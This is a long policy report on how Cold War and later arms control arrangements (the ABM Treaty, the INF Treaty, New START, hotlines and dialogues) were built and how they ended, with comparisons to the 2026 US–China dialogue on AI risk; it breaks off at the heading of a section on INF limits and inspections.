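# How arms control and technical cooperation break down between rival powers, and what this suggests for US–China talks on AI risk

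## Treaties and dialogues between rivals, and the ways they end

Arms control is military cooperation between states that may one day fight each other. The term can refer only to treaties that cap or ban weapons, or also include the hotlines, regular talks and joint technical projects that rivals use to try to manage a shared danger. The United States and the Soviet Union made most of these arrangements, beginning in 1963. Russia took over the Soviet role in 1991, and China has mostly stayed out of the nuclear arrangements.

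Most of the nuclear treaties have since ended. New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. In the same year, the United States and China relaunched official talks on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). These talks follow sixty years of attempts at arms control and technical cooperation between rival powers, many of which failed.

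### What arms control is for

Arms control theory dates from around 1960, and much of it comes from Thomas Schelling, an economist then at Harvard. In *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, Schelling (1960) assumed that each side would keep enough nuclear weapons to hit back after an attack, and looked for ways to make those weapons less dangerous to own. A country whose weapons can survive a surprise attack does not have to fire them in haste, and its enemy has less reason to strike first. A country could therefore improve its own military position while cooperating with its enemy, without disarming.

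A year later, in *The Future of Arms Control*, Schelling made the point in terms of game theory. He argued that war and the preparation for war are not zero-sum, because both sides can lose at once, so both can gain from an agreement. An agreement, he wrote, might make war less likely, limit it if it came, and reduce the costs and risks of preparing for it.

Predictability matters in arms control because a government that cannot see what its rival is building will plan for the worst and spend accordingly, and in a crisis it may misread an exercise as an attack. New START, as reprinted in *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), required a party whose actions might look ambiguous to take steps to reassure the other, for example by explaining an unusual deployment in advance.

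Arms control appears to have saved little money. Arms Control Wonk (2018), a specialist blog, calls the savings "mostly ephemeral" because Russia rebuilt its nuclear forces once it could afford to, and the United States then planned to replace its own for more than a trillion dollars. The blog credits both arms control and nuclear weapons themselves for the avoidance of war. That is plausible but hard to test, because the Cold War happened only once and both were present for most of it.

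### The parts of a treaty

A full arms treaty, such as New START, has five parts: limits, verification, a commission for disputes, a duration and an exit clause.

New START gave each side seven years from the treaty's entry into force to reduce its forces to no more than 1,550 warheads on deployed missiles and bombers, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. Numerical limits need counting rules, which can differ considerably from the physical facts. For example, each deployed bomber counted as one warhead, however many it could carry.

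Verification is how each side checks that the other complies with a treaty. Under New START, each side monitored the other with its own satellites and other sensors, which treaties call "national technical means". Each promised not to interfere with the other's sensors or hide weapons from them. Both also declared their forces in a database and notified each other of changes, and inspectors visited missile, submarine and air bases to check the declarations. The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), or ABM Treaty, which restricted defences against long-range missiles, relied on national technical means alone. Satellites can find a large radar or a launch site, but they cannot count the warheads under a missile's nose cone.

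Questions about compliance go to a consultative commission, a standing body with delegates from both sides. The ABM Treaty's commission dealt with ambiguous situations, accidental interference with satellites and proposals for amendment. New START's commission could also discuss a new kind of weapon that one side believed the other was developing, which matters for any agreement on a technology that keeps changing. Such commissions have no power to enforce compliance. The ABM commission, for example, could not impose sanctions (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2017), and it could clear up a misunderstanding only if both governments wanted to.

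Both open-ended and fixed-term treaties carry risks. The ABM Treaty had no end date, only a joint review every five years, so rules written in 1972 had to cover whatever technology was developed later. New START ran for ten years, with an extension of at most five. The two governments agreed in February 2021 to extend it to 5 February 2026, according to NTI's *Treaty between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*. A fixed term obliges both sides to negotiate again by a set date, even if they are no longer talking by then.

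The exit clause is nearly the same from treaty to treaty. Hansard (1963), the official report of the British Parliament, records an early version in the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. A party could leave on three months' notice if it decided that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject had jeopardised its "supreme interest". The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 (NPT) kept this formula and also required the departing state to notify the UN Security Council and say what the extraordinary events were (Bunn and Timerbaev, 2005). The ABM Treaty required six months' notice and New START three, both with a statement of reasons.

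The departing state decides whether events are extraordinary enough to justify withdrawal. A law journal note, *Interpreting the Withdrawal Clause in Arms Control Treaties*, cites the jurist Schwelb for the view that each party interprets the clause for itself but must do so in good faith, though the clause names nobody to judge good faith. North Korea invoked it in 1993 to leave the NPT, suspended the decision, and revived it in January 2003. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, counts this as the first use of such a clause in a modern multilateral arms control agreement. The clause has never been able to keep a determined state in a treaty, but it gives the other side some months to bargain or prepare and requires the departing state to give its reasons in writing.

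The Moscow Treaty of 2002, a short US–Russian agreement on warhead numbers, allowed either side to withdraw on three months' written notice without giving a reason, according to the text that Outlook India published.

### Pledges, hotlines and dialogues

Much of what rivals agree on never becomes a treaty. The least binding form of agreement is the political commitment, a promise without legal force. In 2001 President George W. Bush announced that he would cut deployed US strategic warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 and suggested that Russia might do the same. Russia wanted a binding agreement, according to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Executive Report 111-6*, and the result was the Moscow Treaty. That treaty was easy to leave, so Russia gained less from its legal form than one might expect.

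Pledges are easy to make and repeat. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev declared in 1985 that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. Five nuclear powers repeated the statement in January 2022, shortly before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and the presidents of China, Russia and the United States did so again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that the Shenzhen statement set out no steps towards limiting arsenals or managing the risks.

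A hotline is a communications link for emergencies. It sets no limits, and it is useful only if someone answers. An incident channel is a more specific kind of hotline, used to tell the other side about a dangerous event and ask about it. A standing dialogue is a series of official meetings on a subject, with or without results. The five nuclear powers have held one, called the "P5 process", since 2010. Daryl Kimball writes in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) that it has produced nothing tangible on arms control or disarmament.

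Such hotlines and dialogues are confidence-building measures. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, define these as steps that reduce risk through transparency and cooperation, whereas arms control proper uses agreed limits and reductions.

The US–China AI dialogue, which the White House calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue, is a confidence-building measure. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* lists the aims that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described in November 2026: to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models, keep human judgment in control and set up a direct channel for serious incidents. None of these aims caps what either country may build. Because there is no treaty, either side could stop attending without giving notice or invoking an exit clause.

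### Four kinds of ending

Withdrawal means leaving a treaty lawfully under its exit clause, after giving the required notice. The United States left the ABM Treaty this way. President George W. Bush gave formal notice on 13 December 2001, according to Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*, and the withdrawal took effect six months later.

Suspension means no longer carrying out duties under an agreement, or halting a dialogue, without formally ending it. Russia suspended New START in February 2023. The treaty had no provision for suspension, so Russia did not have to observe a notice period. Suspending the treaty also left Russia the option of returning to it.

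In a secret violation, a state stays in an agreement but hides that it is breaking it. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 ban on biological weapons and then ran a large weapons programme, using a civilian organisation called Biopreparat as cover.

A channel fails through disuse when it still exists on paper but one side does not answer or use it. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

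A treaty can also expire, as New START did. Expiry requires no decision, so the causes of the breakdown usually lie in earlier decisions. For New START, these included Russia's suspension of the treaty and, as Kimball recounts, President Donald Trump's refusal of a Russian offer to keep observing the central limits while the two sides worked out a new framework.

One kind of ending can also lead to another. The first Trump administration cited a Russian violation when it announced that it would leave the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned a whole class of land-based missiles, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2019). Legally, the US withdrew, but an account of how the treaty ended should start before the withdrawal notice, with the violation the administration cited.

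Some arrangements collapse in a crisis. The United States and Russia had met three times for a strategic stability dialogue under President Joe Biden, but Washington broke it off when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Other arrangements weaken over years until a crisis or a change of government ends them. According to the chronology in Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026), on-site inspections under New START stopped in 2020, three years before the treaty's suspension and six before its expiry. START II, a 1990s treaty on deeper cuts, never took effect because in 2000 the Russian parliament made its entry into force conditional on US ratification of separate missile defence agreements.

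Support for treaties also shifts when governments change. According to the Congressional Research Service, treaty implementation slowed under Bill Clinton, George W. Bush usually preferred unilateral or ad hoc measures, and Barack Obama returned to negotiation with Russia before Donald Trump announced the US withdrawal from the INF Treaty. An agreement that needs steady work from both governments has to survive these changes in policy.

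Insulation means keeping a dialogue or agreement running while the wider relationship is in trouble. It is the remedy when the arrangement was working just before the crisis, but it would preserve very little if the arrangement had already stopped working. It is not always clear which case applies. China and the United States met on nuclear arms control in November 2023, and China then chose not to continue, citing US arms transfers to Taiwan. This is linkage, which means making progress on one issue depend on conduct on another, but after a single meeting it is hard to say how much insulation would have preserved.

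### The arrangements from 1963 to 2026

| Agreed | Arrangement | Form | How it ended, or where it stood in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 | Washington–Moscow hotline | Emergency link | Still in place |
| 1972 | ABM Treaty | Treaty, no end date | US withdrawal, 2002 |
| 1972 | Biological Weapons Convention | Multilateral treaty without inspections | In force; secret Soviet violation through Biopreparat |
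| 1972 | Incidents at Sea Agreement | US–Soviet rules for warships and aircraft | Never formally ended |
| 1987 | INF Treaty | Treaty with on-site inspections | US withdrawal, 2019, after allegations of Russian violation |
| 1991 | Nunn–Lugar programme | US help in securing and dismantling Soviet weapons | Work in Russia wound down by stages, mostly over by the end of 2014 |
| 1998 | International Space Station | Multinational technical project | Still running, with Russia and the United States as partners |
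| 2008 | US–China defence telephone link | Hotline | Exists on paper; periods of disuse |
| 2010 | New START | Treaty with on-site inspections | Russian suspension, 2023; expiry, February 2026 |
| 2023 | US–China nuclear arms control talks | Dialogue | One meeting; China did not continue |
| 2026 | US–China AI dialogue | Dialogue with a planned incident channel | First session in September; channel still under negotiation in November |

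The last row is the least settled. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry placed the September session within the two countries' trade consultations. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reported that the details of the incident channel were still undecided on 19 November.

All three US–Russian treaties in the table that capped or banned weapons have ended, while the hotline, the naval agreement and the space station remain. Modest arrangements may be sturdier, or states may seldom bother to leave an arrangement that demands little of them, in which case we can learn less from its survival than it seems. This report has to use the cases to separate these explanations in order to answer its main question of what makes an arrangement between rivals last, and whether US–China work on AI risk has those features.

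There are good reasons to be careful about applying lessons from missile treaties to AI. Fujimoto and Benz cite three differences from an essay by Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison: private companies lead the development of AI, AI is digital while weapons are physical, and the technology may change while diplomats are still negotiating. Fujimoto and Benz add a fourth difference, which concerns verification. INF inspectors could tell a banned missile from a permitted one that looked identical by measuring the neutrons it emitted, but nobody has a comparable instrument for AI models.

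The older record is still useful despite these differences. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that several uses of the comparison do not depend on close similarity. If a safeguard worked for missiles but cannot work for AI, it helps to know that before basing an agreement on it.

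## The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 to 2002

The ABM Treaty limited defences against long-range missiles for thirty years. It survived a Soviet violation and an American attempt to reinterpret it, both in the tense 1980s. The United States withdrew in 2002, when its relations with Russia were unusually warm, citing threats from countries and groups that had never been parties to the treaty.

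### Why a shield invites more missiles

The case for two enemies agreeing to stay undefended starts from the ability to retaliate after an attack, which Schelling assumed both sides would keep. If one side builds interceptors across its territory, the other can no longer count on its missiles getting through, so it builds more of them or puts more warheads on each. The first side then faces a larger force and needs more interceptors, and both end up spending a great deal without becoming safer.

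Missile defenses can also make a crisis more dangerous. Interceptors that would be useless against a full attack might stop the few missiles an enemy had left after a surprise strike. A country with such defenses therefore has more to gain from striking first, and its rival has more reason to fire early.

Henry Kissinger, President Richard Nixon's national security adviser, told Congress in June 1972 that the treaty would reduce "the incentive for continuing deployment of offensive systems". According to *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* (Burr, 2001), a collection of declassified files, the timing mattered because both sides expected to fit missiles with several warheads, each aimed at a different target, which offered a quick way to overwhelm a missile shield. The negotiators wrote the link between defence and offence into the treaty's preamble (*Treaty Between the United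 States of America and the Union of Soviet*, "The World and Japan" Database, 1972).

Kissinger had not always held this view. He had advised Nixon that a ban on missile defences was "probably not in our interest", since it would help the Soviet Union to retaliate. In 1969 the Nixon administration planned a 12-site system called Safeguard to stop accidental Soviet launches and attacks by a small future Chinese force. Nixon and Kissinger also wanted to use Safeguard as a bargaining chip, but the Senate approved it only on the vice president's casting vote, and Congress never funded the whole system.

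In April 1970 the Americans offered to limit each side to defending its capital. As Burr reads the files, Nixon and Kissinger may have expected Moscow to refuse, which would have helped them get more money from Congress. But Moscow was interested. In August, CIA analysts noted that the Soviets had scaled back their defences around Moscow, probably because a determined attack could overwhelm them. So the two governments gave up missile defences that worked badly and that, in the American case, Congress did not want to pay for. That made the treaty easier to sign, but it also meant that the bargain depended partly on missile defence remaining unattractive.

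### What the treaty allowed

Article I, in the text held by the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, banned any defence of a country's whole territory and any "base for such a defense". Each side could still defend two sites, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos. The silo site could have up to 100 launchers and 100 interceptors within a radius of 150 kilometres, according to the text in Russian Life (2012), and the capital site had the same limits on launchers and interceptors. Russian Life's *1972 ABM Treaty* (2008) explains that the two sites had to be at least 1,300 kilometres apart so that they could not merge into a regional defence.

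The treaty also banned developing, testing or deploying defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. New early-warning radars had to be on the edge of the country and face outward, because a large radar in the interior could help guide interceptors over the country's own territory. Such radars also take years to build, so one in the wrong place would be an early sign of a nationwide defence.

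A protocol signed in 1974 cut the allowance to one site each. The Soviet Union kept its defences around Moscow, and the United States kept those at its missile field near Grand Forks, North Dakota. Congress soon shut down the Grand Forks defences, so for most of the treaty's life the United States did not use the one site it was allowed.

### Krasnoyarsk and the Strategic Defense Initiative

In 1983 American satellites found a very large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, far inside the country and facing across Soviet territory. Article VI(b) of the treaty allowed each country to place early-warning radars only "along the periphery of its national territory and oriented outward", as quoted in a US government message published by the State Department's Office of the Historian. The Soviet government claimed the radar was for tracking objects in space.

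Soviet officials knew that the radar contradicted the treaty, as the arms control official Vitaly Katayev conceded in a December 1986 note now at the National Security Archive. In June 1986, the CIA had concluded that the radar was meant to close a gap in the Soviet early-warning network, but its report stayed secret until 2000. According to the National Security Archive, the Soviets had put the radar in the wrong place to save money and to be near transport links. The radar was a real violation, but the CIA's explanation made it look more like a damaging shortcut than the start of a national missile defense.

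The Soviets also made a counter-charge. Their paper *Considerations On issues relating to “violations” of the ABM Treaty* pointed out that the United States had put a large new radar into service at Thule, Greenland, outside its own territory.

The dispute came to a head in August 1988. According to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, the Soviet negotiator Viktor Karpov told his American counterpart over lunch that Moscow recognised the radar was in the wrong location and would remove all but its space-tracking functions. Washington wanted the whole radar dismantled. The treaty's five-yearly review ended without agreement, and the United States declared new nuclear arms agreements "impossible" until the Soviets dismantled it. The Los Angeles Times article *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says* reported that Washington was also considering declaring a "material breach", which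 would have given it legal grounds to end the treaty.

Moscow stopped building the radar that October. A year later Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze admitted the violation to the Soviet parliament, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989). He called the radar a strategic blunder that had put the treaty at risk and made Washington wary of signing other treaties. He said the Soviet leadership had needed four years to sort the matter out.

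The violation was easier to settle than most because it was too big to hide from satellites and could be reversed by demolition. Washington also had leverage because Moscow wanted a new treaty on long-range weapons. Moscow also wanted to save the ABM Treaty because it was the main legal obstacle to an American programme that Moscow feared.

That programme was the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which President Ronald Reagan announced in 1983. It was to include weapons in space, and the treaty banned even testing those. From 1985 the administration argued for a "broad interpretation" based on Article II, which defined an ABM system as "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. On this reading, the ban on testing covered only those 1972 technologies, so the United States could test lasers and other new devices in space as long as it did not deploy them. On the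 traditional reading, the listed components were only examples, and the ban covered any system built to shoot down missiles.

The negotiating record supports the traditional interpretation. The files Burr collected show that American negotiators worked on the definition to limit competition in futuristic systems. Several participants in the talks attacked the broad interpretation, and Congress refused to fund tests that depended on it. The dispute also helped cause the 1986 Reykjavik summit to fail. Reagan and George H. W. Bush kept the broad interpretation as official policy, but the Clinton administration dropped it soon after taking office. SDI never produced a space weapon ready to deploy, so no government had to choose between keeping the treaty and deploying one.

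### From the 1998 missile launch to the withdrawal notice

When the Soviet Union collapsed, the 1972 text did not make clear which successor states were now parties or how to distinguish shorter-range defences from banned long-range ones. The consultative commission held numerous sessions on both questions after the treaty review of October 1993, according to Fredsakademiet's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet*. The governments signed agreements in 1997, but Clinton never sent them to the Senate, where many Republicans wanted the treaty itself to end.

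In July 1998 a commission appointed by Congress and chaired by Donald Rumsfeld, a former defence secretary, warned that North Korea or Iran could build a missile able to reach the United States within about five years of deciding to do so, and that Washington might get little notice. On 31 August North Korea fired a three-stage rocket over Japan. The rocket failed to put a satellite into orbit, but it had more stages than US intelligence had expected, and the launch made the commission's warning look prescient. The next year Congress made it national policy to deploy a missile defence as soon as the technology allowed.

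Clinton tried to fit a small missile defence within the treaty by asking Russia to accept a site in Alaska, but Russia refused. In September 2000, after failed interceptor tests, he left the decision on deployment to his successor.

George W. Bush wanted much more freedom than one extra site would give him. His defence department planned five interceptor silos at Fort Greely in Alaska, tests with radars that the treaty did not allow for that purpose, and research on a space-based laser. Even so, the two governments seemed close to a deal in early November 2001. Burr, writing that month, described reports of an arrangement that would cut nuclear forces and allow more American tests while keeping the treaty in place for now. The Pentagon had already postponed some tests because Washington needed Russian help after the attacks of 11 September. Burr added that the White House still wanted to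 scrap the treaty eventually, and that Moscow had shown no interest in withdrawing jointly.

The United States gave notice of its withdrawal on 13 December 2001 in a diplomatic note to Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine. *U.S. Diplomatic Notes on ABM Treaty* (U.S. Department of State, 2001) gives the text. As the treaty required, the note listed the "extraordinary events" behind the decision: states and "non-state entities" were seeking weapons of mass destruction, some had shown that they were prepared to use them against the United States, and several countries were developing long-range missiles. The note made no accusations against Russia and described the relationship with Moscow as "cooperative rather than adversarial".

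Part of this reasoning was weak, because the attackers of 11 September had used hijacked airliners, which no missile defence would have stopped. The missile threat was a more serious reason, but no hostile state outside the established nuclear powers could yet hit the American mainland. The United States was leaving because of a danger it expected, and the treaty let it judge for itself whether that justified withdrawal.

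Vladimir Putin replied the same day. In *Russian President Vladimir Putin's response to the U.S. decision to withdraw* (2001), he called the decision a mistake but not a surprise, and said that it did not threaten Russia's security. The White House's *Response to Russian Statement on U.S. ABM Treaty Withdrawal* (2001) welcomed his statement and agreed that the decision did not threaten Russia. The withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002, and work on the Alaska site began within days.

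### What 44 interceptors could do

Putin explained his calm by saying that Russia had long been able to penetrate missile defences, "unlike other nuclear powers" apart from the United States. Simple arithmetic shows why the same shield could worry China but not Russia.

The United States eventually deployed 44 interceptors. If it fired four at each incoming warhead, it could engage at most 11 warheads. If each interceptor had an even chance of hitting, and the misses were independent, all four would miss one time in 16, and the defence would stop about 10 of the 11 warheads. Decoys would lower the figure further.

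| | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|
| Warheads able to reach the United States (illustrative) | 1,700 | 20 |
| Arriving if the shield stops 11 | 1,689 | 9 |
| Left after a first strike destroys half | 850 | 10 |
| Arriving if the shield then stops 11 | 839 | 0 |

The Russian figure is the lower end of the range agreed in 2002. The Chinese figure assumes one warhead on each of the roughly 20 long-range missiles that China had around 2001. The table shows why a Chinese planner in 2001 had reason to fear that a US first strike, together with a modest shield, might leave China unable to retaliate. The balance in the table never existed, because the United States did not reach 44 interceptors until 2017, by which time China had more missiles than in 2001.

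The obvious remedy was to add warheads. Eleven more would cancel out the whole shield, and the defender would need 44 more interceptors to catch up. At four interceptors per warhead, the defender has to spend at least as much as the attacker to keep up, unless an interceptor costs less than a quarter as much as a warhead. China was not a party to the treaty and had no say in its end, and the same problem arises with other two-party limits.

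### The consequences in Russia

Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II the day after the US withdrawal took effect. START II would have banned land-based missiles with more than one warhead, the kind best suited to overwhelming missile defences. The Russian parliament's ratification law of April 2000, quoted in Russian Life's *U.S. Withdrawal from the ABM Treaty* (2000), had named US withdrawal from the ABM Treaty as grounds for leaving START II. But START II had already stalled before the withdrawal, because the US Senate was unlikely to approve the missile defence agreements on which it depended.

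Wider cooperation between the two countries survived the US withdrawal. Bush and Putin signed the Moscow Treaty in May 2002, three weeks before the ABM Treaty ended. Cimbala writes that Putin refused to use the withdrawal as a reason to derail further arms control or security cooperation. Russia's deployed arsenal kept shrinking for years, and in 2010 the two countries agreed on the lower limits of New START. The withdrawal did not set off a quick Russian buildup, though an ageing arsenal and a shortage of money probably did as much as goodwill to keep the numbers down.

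The resentment surfaced in March 2018, when Putin presented new weapons, including a heavy missile, a hypersonic gliding warhead, a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered torpedo, and called them a response to the American withdrawal. *The Golden Dome Proposal is Destabilizing and Dangerous* (Lamb and Grego, 2026) also connects the weapons with the end of the treaty. The designs partly support this connection, because a torpedo that crosses an ocean underwater, or a cruise missile that can approach from any direction, is hard to explain except as a way around enemy missile defences.

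However, Soviet engineers had begun work on a gliding warhead in the 1980s in response to SDI, while the treaty was still in force. So the weapons are better evidence that missile defence provokes new offensive weapons than that the withdrawal provoked them. Putin also had domestic reasons to blame Washington, since he was speaking less than three weeks before a presidential election.

### Was the treaty out of date?

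Bush argued that the treaty belonged to a conflict that had ended. In The American Presidency Project's *Remarks Announcing the United States Withdrawal From the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*, he said that the Soviet Union no longer existed, and neither did the hostility that had kept thousands of weapons on alert. He called deterrence between Washington and Moscow a "grim theory" from that time, and said the treaty prevented the United States from protecting its people against terrorists and "rogue" states.

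He was right that the threat would grow, but he overestimated how fast. North Korea first tested a missile with intercontinental range in 2017, nineteen years after the Rumsfeld Commission reported. Had the 1972 terms still applied, the United States could not lawfully have built a nationwide defence against it.

The argument that Russia was now a friend has held up less well. National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives 6.2* (2026), a collection from an American defence institute that reprints Bush's speech, criticises reductions that it says left the United States and its allies less able to counter Russia, among others. If Russia can become an adversary again, its reaction to American missile defences matters again.

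Critics at the time thought the United States could have had a missile defence without leaving the treaty. The Arms Control Association's *The U.S. Decision to Withdraw From the ABM Treaty* records Putin's claim that Russia would have amended the treaty to allow American testing, as well as doubts in Congress and among allies about rushing ahead with unproven technology. The reported deal of November 2001 makes Putin's claim about testing believable. It is much less certain that he would have accepted a deployed national defence, because Moscow had refused to accept one when Clinton proposed it.

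The evidence therefore supports a narrower criticism than critics often make, which is that Bush did not need to withdraw in December 2001. The United States could have kept testing without leaving the treaty, and it had nothing ready to deploy. Unless Russia changed its position, though, the United States would eventually have had to choose between keeping the treaty's central ban and building a defence against North Korea. The evidence is not enough to tell whether Russia and China would have built fewer or different weapons had the treaty lasted, because both had other reasons to modernise their forces.

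### Golden Dome

In 2001 Washington promised a limited defence against small attackers. In January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered plans for a much larger one, now called Golden Dome, to stop missiles from "peer, near-peer, and rogue adversaries". The peer adversaries are Russia and China. The plans include interceptors in orbit, which the ABM Treaty had banned. The drafters of 1972 had tried to prevent this kind of expansion by prohibiting even a "base" for a national defence. The plans give some support to the old Russian and Chinese suspicion that the United States would expand a limited defence.

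It is less clear what the United States will build. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that the Congressional Budget Office put the cost of a system that fully met Trump's order at $1.2 trillion over 20 years. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, gave a figure of $185 billion over 10 years. In September 2026 he said the priority was to stop attacks by rogue states and surprise strikes on the national leadership. The first stage, due by 2028, would mostly connect existing defences, and newer technologies would follow by 2035. Twelve contractors had passed ground tests for orbital interceptors, and flight tests were due to begin in 2027.

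A Senate committee's draft budget in November 2026 offered Golden Dome $9.4 billion for the coming year, about $8.1 billion less than the administration wanted, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding to*. The Cato Institute's *Senate Decreases Golden Dome Funds in Recent Appropriations* welcomed the cut and cited an estimate by Lamb and Grego that the United States had spent around $500 billion on ballistic missile defence over seven decades.

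In May 2025 Russia and China jointly accused Washington of seeking the ability to strike first, and said that its plans put "hardly surmountable obstacles" in the way of nuclear arms control (Liang 2025, *China, Russia Sharpen ‘Golden Dome’ Missile Defense Critique*). In May 2026, days after Trump had met Xi Jinping, they again objected, saying that Golden Dome contradicted the principle of keeping strategic offence and defence in balance, according to Soha's *Vì sao Nga*. This is close to the argument Kissinger made to Congress in 1972. It also suits two governments that are adding to their own arsenals. CSIS's *Golden Dome for America* notes that China has tested a weapon that travels partly through orbit and could itself break the 1967 treaty on outer space if used.

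Golden Dome may end up as a modest extension of the existing system, which Russia could ignore as it ignored the plans of 2001. But the Pentagon has kept the design so secret that it refused to brief even the Congressional Budget Office. The ABM Treaty limited each side to 100 interceptors, which the other could check by satellite. Without such a limit, Russian and Chinese planners have to decide now what to build against an American defense of unknown size in 2035, and the cautious choice is to assume it will be large.

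## The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, 1987 to 2019

The INF Treaty eliminated all US and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union had walked out of the talks in 1983, and the treaty became possible only when Mikhail Gorbachev stopped demanding a deal on missile defence at the same time. The treaty ended in 2019 after a long dispute over one Russian missile. By then the United States also wanted to match Chinese missiles that the treaty had never covered.

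### The walkout of 1983

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a missile with three warheads and a range of about 4,000 kilometres. From Soviet territory it could hit most of NATO's European members, but not the United States. European governments feared that an American president would not risk American cities to answer an attack confined to Europe.

NATO responded in December 1979 with its "dual-track" decision (Congressional Research Service, *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, 2019). The United States would place 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 cruise missiles, which fly like small pilotless aircraft, in five European countries from 1983. Meanwhile, it would try to negotiate limits with Moscow. The allies doubted that the Soviet Union would bargain away the SS-20 unless it faced a similar threat. In November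 1981, President Ronald Reagan offered to cancel the American missiles if the Soviets scrapped all of theirs, in Asia as well as Europe. Moscow's counter-offers would have kept many SS-20s in place.

The Soviet leadership hoped that European voters would stop the deployment. Nearly 3 million people protested across Europe in October 1983, and late that month Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader, threatened to leave the talks if the missiles arrived on schedule. According to Time's *A Soviet Walkout*, his negotiators stayed on after the first cruise missiles reached Britain because they wanted to keep pressure on West Germany, whose parliament had yet to vote. It approved the missiles on 22 November. The Soviet delegate opened the next day's session in Geneva, the shortest of the negotiation, by reading his closing remarks.

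The walkout gained Moscow very little. The American missiles kept arriving, and the Soviet Union had left the talks where it could bargain for their removal. Reagan said the same day that he was ready to resume at once (Reagan Library, 1983), which made it harder to blame him for the break. Gorbachev later told an interviewer that the Soviet leadership had come to see its own missile deployment as a mistake because it had brought the American Pershings to Europe (Gorbachev Foundation, 2012).

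### Reykjavik and the separation of issues

Restarting the talks took over a year, mainly because of SDI, Reagan's missile defence programme. In January 1985 the two foreign ministers agreed to hold new negotiations in three groups, covering long-range weapons, intermediate-range weapons, and space and defence. Their joint statement, quoted by the Office of the Historian, said that the two sides would resolve all these questions "in their interrelationship". The terms of the talks, which began that March, therefore linked the three subjects.

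At Reykjavik in October 1986, Reagan and Gorbachev settled most of the terms for intermediate-range missiles. Neither side would keep any in Europe, and each could keep 100 warheads elsewhere, the Soviet ones in Asia and the American ones at home. But Gorbachev would accept these terms only as part of a package that also confined SDI to the laboratory, and Reagan refused. The summit ended with nothing signed. Some Soviet officials then hinted at a separate missile deal, until a spokesman said "we cannot divide this package", as the Los Angeles Times' *Moscow Bars Separate Euromissile Pact* reported.

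Four months later Moscow divided the package. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2019) show how the decision came about. In early February 1987 a group of prominent Americans, including Henry Kissinger, visited Moscow and told the Soviet military chief that the package approach could not work. On 25 February Gorbachev's adviser Alexander Yakovlev wrote a memorandum recommending that the Soviet Union "untie" the package. He argued mostly from American politics. Reagan had two years left and the Iran-Contra scandal had weakened him, so only a large new offer would get his administration to negotiate seriously. The Soviet Union was also about to resume nuclear testing, which would look bad in Europe. The Politburo, the Soviet Union's top decision-making body, agreed the next day.

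Gorbachev announced on 28 February that the Soviet Union would sign a separate agreement on medium-range missiles "without delay". In his statement, reproduced in the Office of the Historian's *Telegram From the Delegation to the Nuclear and Space Talks in Geneva*, he pointed out that Western governments had repeatedly said such a deal would be easy to reach if negotiated separately. West Germany's foreign minister said the offer removed "the main obstacle", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Several European Nations Applaud Soviet Missile Offer* (1987). The Americans had a draft treaty ready by 4 March.

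Separating the missile talks from SDI worked because the two leaders were already close to agreement on missiles but disagreed fundamentally about SDI. Linking two issues can win a concession only if the other side wants the deal more than what it is asked to give up, and Reagan had shown at Reykjavik that he would rather lose the missile deal than limit SDI. Insisting on those limits also hurt the Soviet Union, because the Pershing IIs, which could reach Soviet targets within minutes, would stay in Germany until there was a treaty. By dropping the demand, the Soviet Union gave up less than it seemed to, since the ABM Treaty still restricted space defences and Congress was reluctant to fund tests that stretched its limits.

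Gorbachev's statement kept the link between SDI and long-range weapons. Moscow dropped that link only in September 1989, and the two countries signed START, their treaty on long-range weapons, in July 1991. They had signed the INF Treaty on 8 December 1987, a little over nine months after Gorbachev's statement. START was more complicated, so the link to SDI explains only part of why it took longer.

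Separating the issues left some disputes unresolved, and the Soviet Union made most of the later concessions. Gorbachev agreed to include the new SS-23 missile, although the Soviets put its range at only 400 kilometres, below the treaty's lower limit. The Soviet Union destroyed 239 of them, which many of its officers resented. In July he also gave up the missiles in Asia, so neither side had to check that mobile launchers had not moved west. In August Chancellor Helmut Kohl promised to scrap West Germany's 72 older Pershings once the superpowers' missiles were gone.

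### Limits and inspections

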